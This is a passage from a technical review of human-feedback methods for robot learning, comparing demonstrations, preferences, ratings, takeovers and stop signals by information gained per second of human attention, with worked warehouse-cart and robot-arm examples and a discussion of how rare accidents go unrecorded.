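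Ratings give the most information per second of attention when nobody has to watch live. If someone rates a recording at four times normal speed, a six-second pass takes 1.5 seconds to view and one second to rate. Even if one rating in ten is wrong, this gives 0.21 bits per second, over ten times the rate of a live stop in ordinary work. But a program first has to find the useful passes in the log, and the cart must be safe to leave unattended during them.

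These rates also fall as the cart learns. After one unreliable rating of "acceptable" at 0.55 metres, a second rating at the same distance would add 0.21 bits, assuming the operator's errors are independent. Rating a pass at 0.35 metres instead would add 0.53 bits. The learner's choice of question can therefore matter as much as the form of feedback.

### Demonstrations first, questions later

Jeon and colleagues propose that the robot calculate the expected gain from each form of feedback and ask for the one with the largest. In the environments they tested, demonstrations were best at first, when the robot knew little about the reward, and comparisons were best later. Their formula does not account for the human time each form takes, though they note that this may differ between forms and would be straightforward to add. One referee had urged them to address the burden of giving feedback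 because it varies from one situation to another, according to the reviews published by NeurIPS, the conference that accepted the paper.

DemPref, a method from Bıyık and colleagues, also starts with demonstrations, then asks the person to choose between pairs of robot movements. They proved that, under their model of how people demonstrate, this order yields at least as much information as leaving the demonstrations until last. This is because a demonstration gives the same information whenever it comes, but a robot that already has one can choose better questions.

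One study measured the benefit of adding a demonstration to comparisons, using simulated people in three tasks. The robot learned the reward as accurately from one demonstration and ten comparisons as it did from 30 comparisons alone in a driving task, 35 when landing a spacecraft and 20 when reaching with a robot arm. The demonstration thus replaced between 10 and 25 comparisons, and it is the more efficient choice if it takes a person less time than those comparisons would. With the arm, which is hard to control, three demonstrations led to slower learning than one because their quality was lower.

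DemPref also has a rule for when to stop asking. It subtracts the cost of a question from its information gain:

value = I(w; c) − cost

The robot asks the question with the highest value and stops once even that value is negative. The value can account for the time an answer takes, but someone has to decide how many bits a second of human time is worth. If a second of the operator's time is worth 0.05 bits, a seven-second question has to provide more than 0.35 bits. The unreliable rating at 0.55 metres would provide 0.53 bits the first time, which is enough, but only 0.21 the second time.

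Fifteen people then trained a real robot arm to reach a goal while avoiding an obstacle and staying low. Each used two systems, one that learned from five demonstrations and one from a single demonstration and 15 comparisons. They preferred the second system and thought the robot did the task better with it. Many had struggled to control the arm from a keyboard, yet the group did not rate the system with comparisons as significantly easier to use. Several complained about waiting roughly 45 seconds for the computer to generate each comparison.

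Those 45 seconds of computing time count as attention time if the person has to sit and wait. Fifteen questions would take more than 11 minutes to generate. Since each answer provides at most 1 bit, the rate could not exceed 0.022 bits per second, even before counting the time to watch the movements and answer. A person who could do other work while the computer runs would lose much less time.

The version in that test used an older method, which chooses questions only by how unpredictable the answer is to the robot. It ranks a choice between two identical movements among the best possible questions, because the answer is perfectly unpredictable, even though it teaches the robot nothing. Choosing by information gain avoids this problem. In further tests, 15 people on two simulated tasks and 12 people on the real arm found the questions chosen by information gain easier to answer on all three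 tasks. The researchers had prepared 500,000 possible questions in advance to save time.

### Choosing the form by gain and cost

Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues (2023), in *INQUIRE*, put costs into the choice between forms. Before each question, their program calculates the best demonstration, correction, preference and yes-or-no rating it could ask for. In a correction, the person changes a path the robot has just followed. The program then picks the form with the highest score:

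score = information gain / log(cost)

On one illustrative scale of human effort, a demonstration scores 20, a correction 15, a preference 10 and a yes-or-no rating 5. These values are not measurements of human time.

The tests of INQUIRE used four simulated problems, including landing a spacecraft and arranging toppings on a pizza. With equal costs, the program asked for one demonstration and then mostly for preferences on three of the problems. On the fourth, which did not allow demonstrations, it asked for corrections in the first 14 to 18 questions and then switched to preferences. With the assigned costs, it asked for more yes-or-no ratings, sometimes at the start and sometimes later. On average, INQUIRE learned more accurately than DemPref or methods that used only one form of feedback, and it also performed best relative to cost.

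Its greatest advantage came when the robot had to ask every question from the same starting position, because further demonstrations from there are almost identical to the first and add little. Likewise, if the cart's operator steers away from the same shelf in the same way several times, the later corrections may teach the learner little.

The score divides information gain by the logarithm of the cost, so it is not a rate. A demonstration has four times the cost of a yes-or-no rating but needs only 1.86 times the information gain to get the same score. The score also depends on the unit of cost. If the costs were in minutes, converting them to seconds would lower the 1.86 to 1.24 and could change which form of feedback the program selects. Dividing by the cost itself would avoid both problems.

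The simulated teacher also never made a mistake. Fitzgerald and colleagues point out that the effect of a person's mistake depends on the form of feedback. A flawed demonstration may still be good enough to complete the task, whereas a wrong yes-or-no answer is the opposite of what the person meant. In the cart example, one wrong answer in ten removed almost half the information in a rating, so INQUIRE might use fewer ratings if it accounted for real error rates.

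### More detail in each answer

A preference shows which of two runs is better but not by how much. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) replaced the choice with a slider ranging from a strong preference for one run to a strong preference for the other. The slider in their user studies had 21 positions, so each answer could carry at most 4.4 bits, compared with 1.6 for a choice between "first", "second" and "about equal". The real gain is much smaller because people do not place a slider precisely. Based on trials, Wilde and colleagues set the typical error at 0.35 on a scale from −1 to 1, which is more than three positions.

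In a simulated driving task, the learned priorities were scored on how closely they matched the person's true ones, with 1 as a perfect match. After 20 questions chosen by information gain, the slider reached 0.86 and the three-way choice 0.77.

Wilde and colleagues also ran two studies, with 18 and 14 participants, in which people taught a robot to serve a drink by answering ten questions with each method. The rewards learned from the slider predicted people's answers to new slider questions significantly better than those learned from the three-button choice. But people were about equally satisfied with the robot's final movement under either method, and they found the choice slightly but consistently easier. The researchers compared the methods after equal numbers of questions, so some or all of the slider's advantage per second could disappear if people take longer to answer with it.

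### Equal numbers of examples

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) compared six forms of feedback in ten simulated environments, from walking robots to highway driving. The forms were ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions and descriptive preferences. A description is a score for a group of similar states and actions, and a descriptive preference is a choice of the better of two such groups. A program generated all the feedback from the known true rewards.

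Other forms of feedback matched or surpassed comparisons, the usual choice in this field. The two kinds of description generally produced the best agents, though demonstrations did best for a swimming robot. When the researchers added errors to the feedback, rewards learned from ratings and comparisons became noticeably less accurate, while descriptions were less affected. Moderate errors sometimes improved the final behaviour, particularly with corrections. Metz and colleagues suspect that the errors stopped the learner from relying too heavily on pairs in which both options were almost equally good.

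Each form of feedback had 10,000 examples, but people would need more time to provide some forms than others. All except the descriptions used segments of up to 50 steps. At the cart's ten steps a second, watching 10,000 full-length segments once would take almost 14 hours. Demonstrating or correcting them would keep a person at the controls for about as long, if every attempt succeeded. The researchers acknowledge that descriptions, which did well in simulation, would be difficult to collect from people.

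The experiments also raise a problem with measuring feedback by information gain. A learned reward that closely matched the true one did not reliably produce a better agent, and in one environment a simulated humanoid came close to expert performance with a reward that matched poorly. Information about the reward is useful only if it changes what the agent does. Learning whether the operator wants the cart 0.8 or 0.9 metres from the shelf provides one bit if both are equally likely, but it makes no difference in an aisle where the cart always keeps a metre away.

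Using several forms together had mixed results. Metz and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each form and averaged the six predictions. For one running robot, the average did as well as the best single form. For a two-legged walker, it did no better than a typical form and sometimes worse. Preliminary tests suggested that a few well-chosen forms would do better than all six. They also describe earlier work in which Mehta and Losey trained a single reward model on up to three forms, including demonstrations, preferences and stops. In the cart example, the gains from a stop and a rating would overlap because both reduce the same uncertainty about distance. Combining a stop with a demonstrated manoeuvre would avoid this overlap.

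### Effort as people experience it

Guiding a heavy robot arm for a second is more tiring than watching two videos for a second, so time alone does not measure the effort. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) compared the two kinds of work using a questionnaire with a 0-to-100 scale.

One method is meant for a robot whose teacher has overlooked something. For example, a person showing a robot how to carry coffee may keep it away from the laptop but pay little attention to how close it comes to people. The robot infers from the demonstrations which aspects the person neglected and asks preference questions about them. It also tells the person what to watch for, such as the distance to people.

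Twelve participants answered ten questions on each of two tasks under four conditions: with targeted questions, explanations, both, or neither. From the same number of answers, the robot learned significantly better rewards with either addition, and better still with both. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer and lowered the workload. In simulation, though, directing people's attention to a single aspect eventually limited what the robot learned, because the answers no longer showed how to balance that aspect against the others.

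To find out whether preferences take less work than demonstrations, Merker and colleagues compared the conditions that had explanations with results from an earlier study. In that study, 12 other people guided the robot arm by hand to correct what it had learned.

| Average workload score | Preferences | Demonstrations by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 17.4 | 24.2 |
| Physical demand | 3.8 | 31.7 |
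| Overall without physical demand | 20.1 | 22.7 |

Only the difference in physical demand was statistically significant. If the overall score weights six kinds of demand equally, which fits the averages, physical demand accounts for about two thirds of the 6.8-point difference. Choosing between videos spared people the physical effort, but the study found no clear evidence that it was mentally easier. With 12 people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate difference.

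The comparison does not transfer directly to takeovers. An operator who steers a cart with a joystick does little physical work, so switching to preferences would remove much less of the burden. That operator also has to watch for mistakes and react in time, which the people guiding the arm did not have to do. Merker and colleagues measured how demanding the work felt, and a low score does not mean the work was quick.

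### What the studies counted

| Study | Source of feedback | How it accounts for human effort |
|---|---|---|
| Jeon and colleagues | A general model of human choice | Mentions cost but leaves it out of the formula |
| Bıyık and colleagues | Simulated and real people | Number of questions and demonstrations |
| Fitzgerald and colleagues | Perfect simulated teacher | Assigned costs |
| Wilde and colleagues | Simulated and real people | Number of questions |
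| Metz and colleagues | Program with the true rewards | Number of examples |
| Merker and colleagues | Simulated and real people | Number of questions, workload questionnaire |

None of these comparisons measures how much the learner gained per second of human attention. The closest figure is the 45 seconds in Bıyık and colleagues' study, but that is the computer's running time.

Some of the experiments described in earlier sections timed people, including Li and colleagues' on marking failures and Saunders and colleagues' on Pong. These studies did not calculate information gain, which is difficult for a large neural network because nobody can list all the policies it might learn. The improvement in success per second of human time is a cruder measure but easier to obtain.

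In Tang and Zhi's comparison of takeovers and demonstrations, every 100 seconds of extra human control raised the success rate by about 5 percentage points with full demonstrations, 21 with takeovers switched by hand and 40 with takeovers switched automatically. These figures make takeovers look more efficient than they are, because they leave out the time spent watching.

If the ten successful episodes with takeovers lasted as long from start to finish as the ten extra demonstrations, about 466 seconds per task, the gains would be about 8 points per 100 seconds with manual switching and 11 with automatic switching. Both would still beat the demonstrations, but by much less. The operator must also watch failed episodes, which the takeover data leave out. With manual switching, the advantage over demonstrations would disappear once the operator's total attention reached about 700 seconds per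 task.

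## What safety information is lost without a takeover

A robot trained with lower-effort feedback can improve its success rate more per second of human attention and still learn nothing about an accident that happens once in hundreds of runs. To see what each form of feedback records about such an accident, suppose a robot arm is carrying a box across a table to a bin. At 10 seconds, its policy selects a path that passes too close to a glass. At 12 seconds, half a second before the box would knock the glass off the table, the operator takes over, lifts the box and carries it around the glass, then returns control to the robot at 16 seconds.

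### What the log would contain

| Feedback | Prevention of harm | Onset of danger | Severity | Cause | Recovery action | Return to safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | Yes, if in time | Start of takeover, after a delay | No | No | Yes | Moment of release |
| Nudge | If a small push is enough | Start of push, after a delay | No | No | Only the adjustment | End of push |
| Language correction | If the robot responds in time | Start of sentence, after a delay | If the person mentions it | If the person mentions it | In words | Rarely |
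| Stop signal | If halting is enough | Moment of press, after a delay | No | No | No | No |
| Rating | No | Only which run or segment | On a graded scale | No | No | No |
| Preference | No | No | Only which run was worse | No | No | No |
| Retrospective review | No | Yes, as a marked interval | If the reviewer marks it | If the recording shows it | Only if the robot recovered | Only if the robot recovered |

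Ratings, preferences and reviews usually come after an accident, such as a glass falling, so something else has to prevent it. A stop signal works if the robot arm can halt within half a second and halting is safe. Halting may not be safe if the arm is pouring water from a jug, because the water will keep flowing.

The takeover log records the danger as starting at 12 seconds, although the policy made its mistake at 10 seconds. A reviewer can mark the earlier moment. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people tend to step in when progress stalls, so the time of a takeover may not indicate danger at all.

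A takeover doesn't reliably show how severe the failure would have been. An operator might make the same movement to save a crystal glass or a plastic cup, and a hard push may only mean that the operator started late. A rating can express severity if the scale has enough levels, but a preference shows only that one run was worse than another.

A takeover looks much the same whatever caused the robot's mistake. If a robot carries a box too close to a glass, the camera may have missed the glass, the path may have been too low, or the gripper may have let the box slip. A reviewer can suggest a cause but may guess wrong. *Recover, Don't Just Continue* (2026) avoids this problem by introducing faults deliberately. In some of its tests, the gripper closes too early or opens during transport. The researchers therefore know, as they could not after a natural accident, that the timing was wrong and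 that a different grasp or target would not fix it.

Only a takeover shows the whole recovery movement around the glass, though it may not be the movement the robot needs. In about 40,000 recorded steps of human correction, Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people often followed a different strategy from the one the robot eventually learned, such as grasping an object from the left instead of the right. Both strategies could succeed. A takeover can therefore record a difference in approach as well as a response to danger.

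**Return to safety.** The operator's release at 16 seconds suggests the policy can be trusted again, but Tang and Zhi observed that people often keep control longer than necessary. Without a release, the robot needs another way to find a safe state. *Rewind-IL* (2026) tested a robot that goes back to an earlier point in its run after a failure. This worked when a model trained on images and text had checked the earlier states in advance. When the robot chose the point from its failure signal alone, it did about as badly as with no recovery, because it returned to a point on the path that had led to the failure.

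### What takeovers miss

When a person takes over late, such as a safety driver who brakes just before a collision, the recording shows how to escape the danger but not how to avoid it earlier. From such takeovers, the arm could learn to lift the box at the last moment but still choose a path too close to the glass.

Late corrections seem to be common. In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026), many people who corrected a moving robot did so very late in its movement. The study used the timing of corrections to infer where the person wanted the robot to go. Timing helped most when corrections came early. By the time of a late correction, little movement remained, and people often grabbed the robot close to the goal anyway.

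Delay also makes recovery harder. *Back to the Familiar Future* (2026) disturbed a vision-language-action model's runs in simulation, then applied an automatic recovery method. The robot succeeded 73.3% of the time when recovery began at once, 60.0% when it began 20 steps later and 58.3% after 40 steps. No people took part, so the test shows only how delay lowers a robot's chance of success.

An early takeover has the opposite problem. If the operator takes control at 10.5 seconds, the glass is in little danger, but nobody will know whether the arm would have hit it or turned away by itself. Training on the takeover then teaches the robot to avoid a path that may have been harmless, and an engineer who counts takeovers as near-accidents will overestimate the danger. Some of Zhu and colleagues' experts waited to see whether the agent would recover. Waiting shows whether the takeover was needed,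 but in this example the arm could break the glass.

Logging the policy's rejected plan would help, because an engineer could then check whether the planned path runs through the glass. Jiang and colleagues' system, which shows the operator the next 1.5 seconds of planned motion, already stores such plans for training. In a simulator, an engineer could also restore the state at the moment of the takeover and let the policy continue. Neither check would be conclusive for a real robot, because its policy might have changed its plan after the next camera image.

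### What silence means

If a robot arm moves past a glass and the operator doesn't object, the movement may have been safe, the operator may have missed it, or the operator may have noticed it and decided it wasn't worth interrupting. The log looks the same in all three cases.

Suppose, for illustration, that the arm passes two centimetres from the glass 40 times, and that the operator would call every pass too close if asked. The operator stops ten passes, fails to notice 18 and tolerates 12. A cost function trained with silence counted as approval would get 30 "safe" labels and ten "unsafe" ones, and would estimate a 75% probability that such a pass is safe. Under the majority rule that Chirra and colleagues use for their safety labels, the robot would treat the pass as safe and keep making it.

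Ignoring silence would avoid this mistake. The ten stops would then be the only labels for the close pass, and the robot would treat it as unsafe. But the robot would also have no evidence that passing 30 centimetres away is acceptable, because nobody comments on that either.

A better approach is to estimate how often the operator reacts. Suppose the robot initially assigns a 50% probability that a certain kind of pass is unsafe, and the operator never stops a safe one. If the operator stops 95% of unsafe passes, one silence lowers the probability of danger to about 5%. If the operator stops only a quarter of them, one silence lowers it to only 43%, and it takes ten silences to reach about 5%, assuming the operator's misses are independent. They aren't independent if the arm always blocks the operator's view of the glass, and ten silences then provide no more evidence than one.

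Instructions can also change what trainers mean by silence. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021), a survey, describes an experiment by Cederborg and colleagues in which trainers were told that the agent would take their silence as either praise or criticism. The agent performed well only if it interpreted silence the same way. Such instructions may help separate "safe" from "tolerated", but they cannot reveal a danger the person never noticed.

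In Zhu and colleagues' highway driving tests, Expert Intervention Learning, which treats behaviour as good if no intervention follows, produced the fastest car, but every test run ended in a crash or another failure. The car travelled about 130 units of distance on average, compared with 928 for the method that allows for late interventions. The researchers had already tried to reduce the problem by leaving the 30 steps before each intervention out of the "good" examples. They attribute the failures to an "overly optimistic cost function", which rated driving as good when people had been too slow to stop it.

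A robot can also avoid objections by avoiding the task, like the cart that stands still under RLIF's reward. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) describes a simulated lander whose supervisor stops it whenever it descends too fast near the ground. Under RLIF's reward, the lander learned to stay away from the ground.

A learner can infer more from the absence of a stop when the supervisor is stricter. If the supervisor stops every action that differs from the best one, only the best policy can avoid all stops, whereas a huge number of policies, many of them useless, can do so if the supervisor stops only one particular bad action. Pronovost and colleagues also point out that an action that isn't stopped may still be a mistake, because it leads to a state in which a stop is unavoidable. The arm's choice of path at 10 seconds would be an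 example.

### How many runs to review

Reviewing the runs in which nobody objected could reveal the missed dangers, but rare ones need a large sample. Suppose one run in 500 is dangerous and a reviewer checks 100 runs chosen at random. The chance that none of them is dangerous is

(1 − 1/500)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82.

The reviewer would therefore see no problem 82% of the time, even with perfect attention.

One can also ask which accident rates are compatible with a clean sample. The 95% upper bound is the rate p at which a clean sample of 100 would have a probability of only 5%:

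(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3%.

A clean sample of 100 runs is thus compatible with a rate of dangerous runs as high as about one in 33. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 500 would take about 1,500 clean runs. If each run lasts 30 seconds, reviewing them at four times normal speed would take just over three hours. If the reviewer overlooks one dangerous run in five, the bound from 100 clean runs rises from about 3% to 3.7%.

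A program that selects suspicious runs can make the review far more productive. Suppose it flags 5% of all runs, including 80% of the dangerous ones. About 3.2% of the flagged runs are then dangerous, and the chance of finding no dangerous runs in a review of 100 falls from 82% to 4%. The other 20% of dangerous runs are unflagged, and they are rarer among the unflagged runs than they were among all runs. A warehouse would still need to review a random sample of unflagged runs to find out what its program misses.

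Live supervision has the important advantage of covering every run, but it has the same difficulty with rare events. An operator who watches 500 runs, which would take more than four hours, still has a 37% chance of seeing no dangerous ones. The takeover log would then contain no example of how to save the glass.

### Choosing what to ask about

Instead of waiting for someone to object, a robot can ask about behaviour it is unsure of. Anand, Nwagwu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive querying for reward learning from human feedback*, developed a method at Oregon State University that chooses both the situation to ask about and the form of the question. The robot already knows how to do its task but not which side effects people object to. At first it assumes that every action is safe, which amounts to reading silence as approval. It then asks questions to find out where that is wrong:

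1. Group states with similar features, such as whether an obstacle is present and whether it is fragile.
2. Choose states to ask about. Take at least one from each group, and more from groups in which recent answers differed most from the robot's predictions.
3. Choose a form of question and ask the person.
4. Train a model to predict whether each action causes no harm, mild harm or severe harm. Repeat until the budget for questions runs out or the predictions match the answers closely enough.

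In the experiments, the robot's planner adds a penalty of 5 for mild harm and 10 for severe harm. There are six forms of question:

| Form | What the person does | How the robot labels the actions |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Accepts or rejects an action | Safe or severe |
| Annotated approval | Also says how harmful a rejected action is | Safe, mild or severe |
| Correction | Replaces an unacceptable action | The replacement as safe, all others as severe |
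| Annotated correction | Also says how harmful the robot's action was | The replacement as safe, the robot's action as mild or severe |
| Ranking | Picks the safer of two actions | The chosen one as safe, the other as severe |
| Demonstration | Shows a safe action | The robot's own action as safe if it matches, otherwise severe |

Some of these labels go beyond the person's feedback. When a person ranks two safe actions, the robot still labels one of them severe. It also labels its own action severe if the person demonstrates a different but equally safe one. Both errors overstate danger, unlike the initial assumption, which understates it.

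The robot chooses the form with the highest score:

score = ψ / (V × C) + √( log t / (n + ε) )

Here ψ is the chance that the person will answer, C is the time or effort required, t is the current round number, n is how often the robot has received this form of feedback, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. V measures how far the retrained model's predictions still differ from the person's answers. Anand and colleagues call V the information gain, but since the formula divides by it, a form scores higher when less disagreement remains. The second term raises the score of forms the robot has rarely used.

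Suppose in round 10 approval has ψ = 0.9, C = 1 and V = 0.2, and the robot has received it six times. Approval's score is 4.5 + 0.6 = 5.1. Correction has ψ = 0.6, C = 3 and V = 0.05, and the robot has received it once. Correction's score is 4.0 + 1.5 = 5.5, so the robot asks for a correction despite the higher cost. INQUIRE also weighs information against cost, but its score has no term for the chance of getting no answer.

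Anand and colleagues first tested the method with simulated people on three tasks: driving through a city without damaging grass, crossing a room without breaking vases, and pushing a box past hazards. It caused about as little harm as the other methods for choosing questions, or less. But caution made the robot slower. These are the average costs of completing each task, where lower is better:

| Robot | City | Vases | Box |
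|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores side effects | 36.1 | 36.0 | 39.8 |
| Learns by adaptive questions | 64.8 | 52.7 | 48.3 |
| Knows all penalties from the start | 51.4 | 54.5 | 44.6 |

The method reportedly did not substantially affect task performance. But in the city, its cost was 79% higher than for the robot that ignored side effects and 26% higher than for the one that knew every penalty, so some of the caution seems to have been unnecessary.

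Thirty people then taught a real robot arm to deliver a soft toy and a rigid box across a table of obstacles, some of them fragile. They answered approval and ranking questions by watching simulated clips, and gave corrections and demonstrations by moving the arm by hand. Each person tried four ways of choosing questions:

| Choice of questions | Average penalty for harm | Workload (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
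| Adaptive states and forms | 3.83 | 2.34 |
| Random states, adaptive forms | 11.55 | 2.26 |
| Adaptive states, demonstrations only | 10.50 | 2.56 |
| Earlier method by Ghosal and colleagues | 5.00 | 2.64 |

When the robot chose both the state and the form of feedback, the penalty was about a third of what it was when the robot chose only one of them. The advantage over the earlier method is much less certain, because the difference of 1.17 is smaller than the standard error of the adaptive method's average, which is 1.21. The adaptive method did not have a significantly lower workload than any of the others. Approval feedback took significantly less effort than demonstration.

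This is good evidence for asking about selected situations, and people could judge many of the actions before the real arm performed them. But the method assumes that answers are immediate and accurate, and the tests used small grid worlds. The real arm's description of each state also included whether an obstacle was fragile. A robot that cannot tell a glass from a plastic cup could not learn this distinction from any number of answers. The robot in that study also did not ask how severe the harm was, because it used only the four forms of feedback without annotations.

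### Combinations that researchers have tested

No single form of feedback fills every column of the first table, so the obvious step is to combine forms. Several studies have done this, but usually to raise success rates rather than to prevent rare accidents.

In a study by Zhu and colleagues, experts took over and afterwards rated how late they had been, which supplies some of the missing information about onset and severity. The researchers also tested a version in which people instead compared pairs of recorded segments, making at least as many comparisons as there had been interventions. On the highway, 83% of runs with that version ended in a crash or other failure, compared with 34% when people rated the delay. The gap was only about eight percentage points at the roundabout and six at the intersection. A later review therefore seems to help more when people judge the intervention itself.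 Neither version collected information about the cause.

Bahety and colleagues had people explain their takeovers in words to capture the cause of each danger. These explained takeovers provided information on prevention, recovery and cause, but only for dangers the person had noticed.

Pronovost and colleagues combined stop signals with the base policy. Their method, RIFT, trains a new policy π to maximise

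E[ Σ γᵗ ( −φ − ω × KL( π ‖ π₀ ) ) ]

where φ is the probability of a stop, π₀ is the base policy, γ is again the discount factor and ω sets how heavily departures from the base policy count. An arm that parked itself in a corner would avoid every stop but pay for abandoning the task. RIFT landed successfully where RLIF avoided the ground, and it improved on the base policy with both strict and lenient supervisors.

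The ideal solution provably causes no more stops than the base policy does. This guarantee applies only to stops, so it does not cover dangers the supervisor misses. The method also relies on the base policy for information about the task, so that policy needs to contain something useful about how to get past the glass.

*ARMADA* (Yu, Lv and colleagues, 2025) replaces constant human watching with an automatic alarm. The alarm compares the run so far with successful demonstrations and calls a person if the two differ too much. The arm then returns to an earlier point, and the person restores the scene and takes over to show the robot what to do. Over three rounds on four real tasks, success rose by an average of 25.9 percentage points, more than four times the gain with Sirius, which requires a person to watch throughout. The share of human control fell by 23.3 points, compared with 8.8 for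 Sirius.

The alarm caught about 98% of failures when the robot poured marbles and 78% when it hung a mug. A warning counted as a catch if it came at any time during a failed run, so some may have come too late to prevent the failure. After a late warning, a person can still pick up spilled marbles but can't restore a broken glass.

False alarms would also be a problem when dangers are rare. On the mug task, the alarm went off in about 18% of successful runs. At that rate, a robot with one dangerous run in 500 would call for help unnecessarily about 88 times and still have a 22% chance of missing the dangerous run.

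### Combinations that remain proposals

An operator could stop the robot in time to protect the glass, and a reviewer could later determine when the problem began, how severe it was and what caused it. None of these studies tested that combination by itself. When the operator pressed the stop button, the system would save the preceding ten seconds for the reviewer. Someone would then have to show the robot how to get past the glass, perhaps by rebuilding the scene with a plastic cup. The reviewer would also check a random sample of runs that the operator didn't stop, to estimate how often the operator misses a problem.

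With 30-second runs, the extra viewing would add only 5% to the time the operator already spends watching, since checking 100 of every 500 runs at four times normal speed takes 12.5 minutes. But this approach would save little attention compared with takeovers, because the operator still has to watch every run.

The other proposal is to use takeovers only occasionally, to teach recoveries, and rely on lower-effort labels for the remaining runs. Amin and colleagues' RECAP comes close, since it combines expert takeovers with a success or failure label for each episode. Their results support this as a way to make a robot faster and more reliable, but do not show that it prevents rare harm, which a success label can hide if the robot still completes its task.

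Supervising fewer runs would also give the operator fewer chances to notice danger. If an operator watches only 50 of the 500 runs, chosen at random, the chance of seeing even one dangerous run falls from 63% to about 10%. A lack of feedback on the other 450 runs would show only that nobody was watching. The robot would need a separate safeguard during those runs, such as a reliable automatic stop or a table without glasses.
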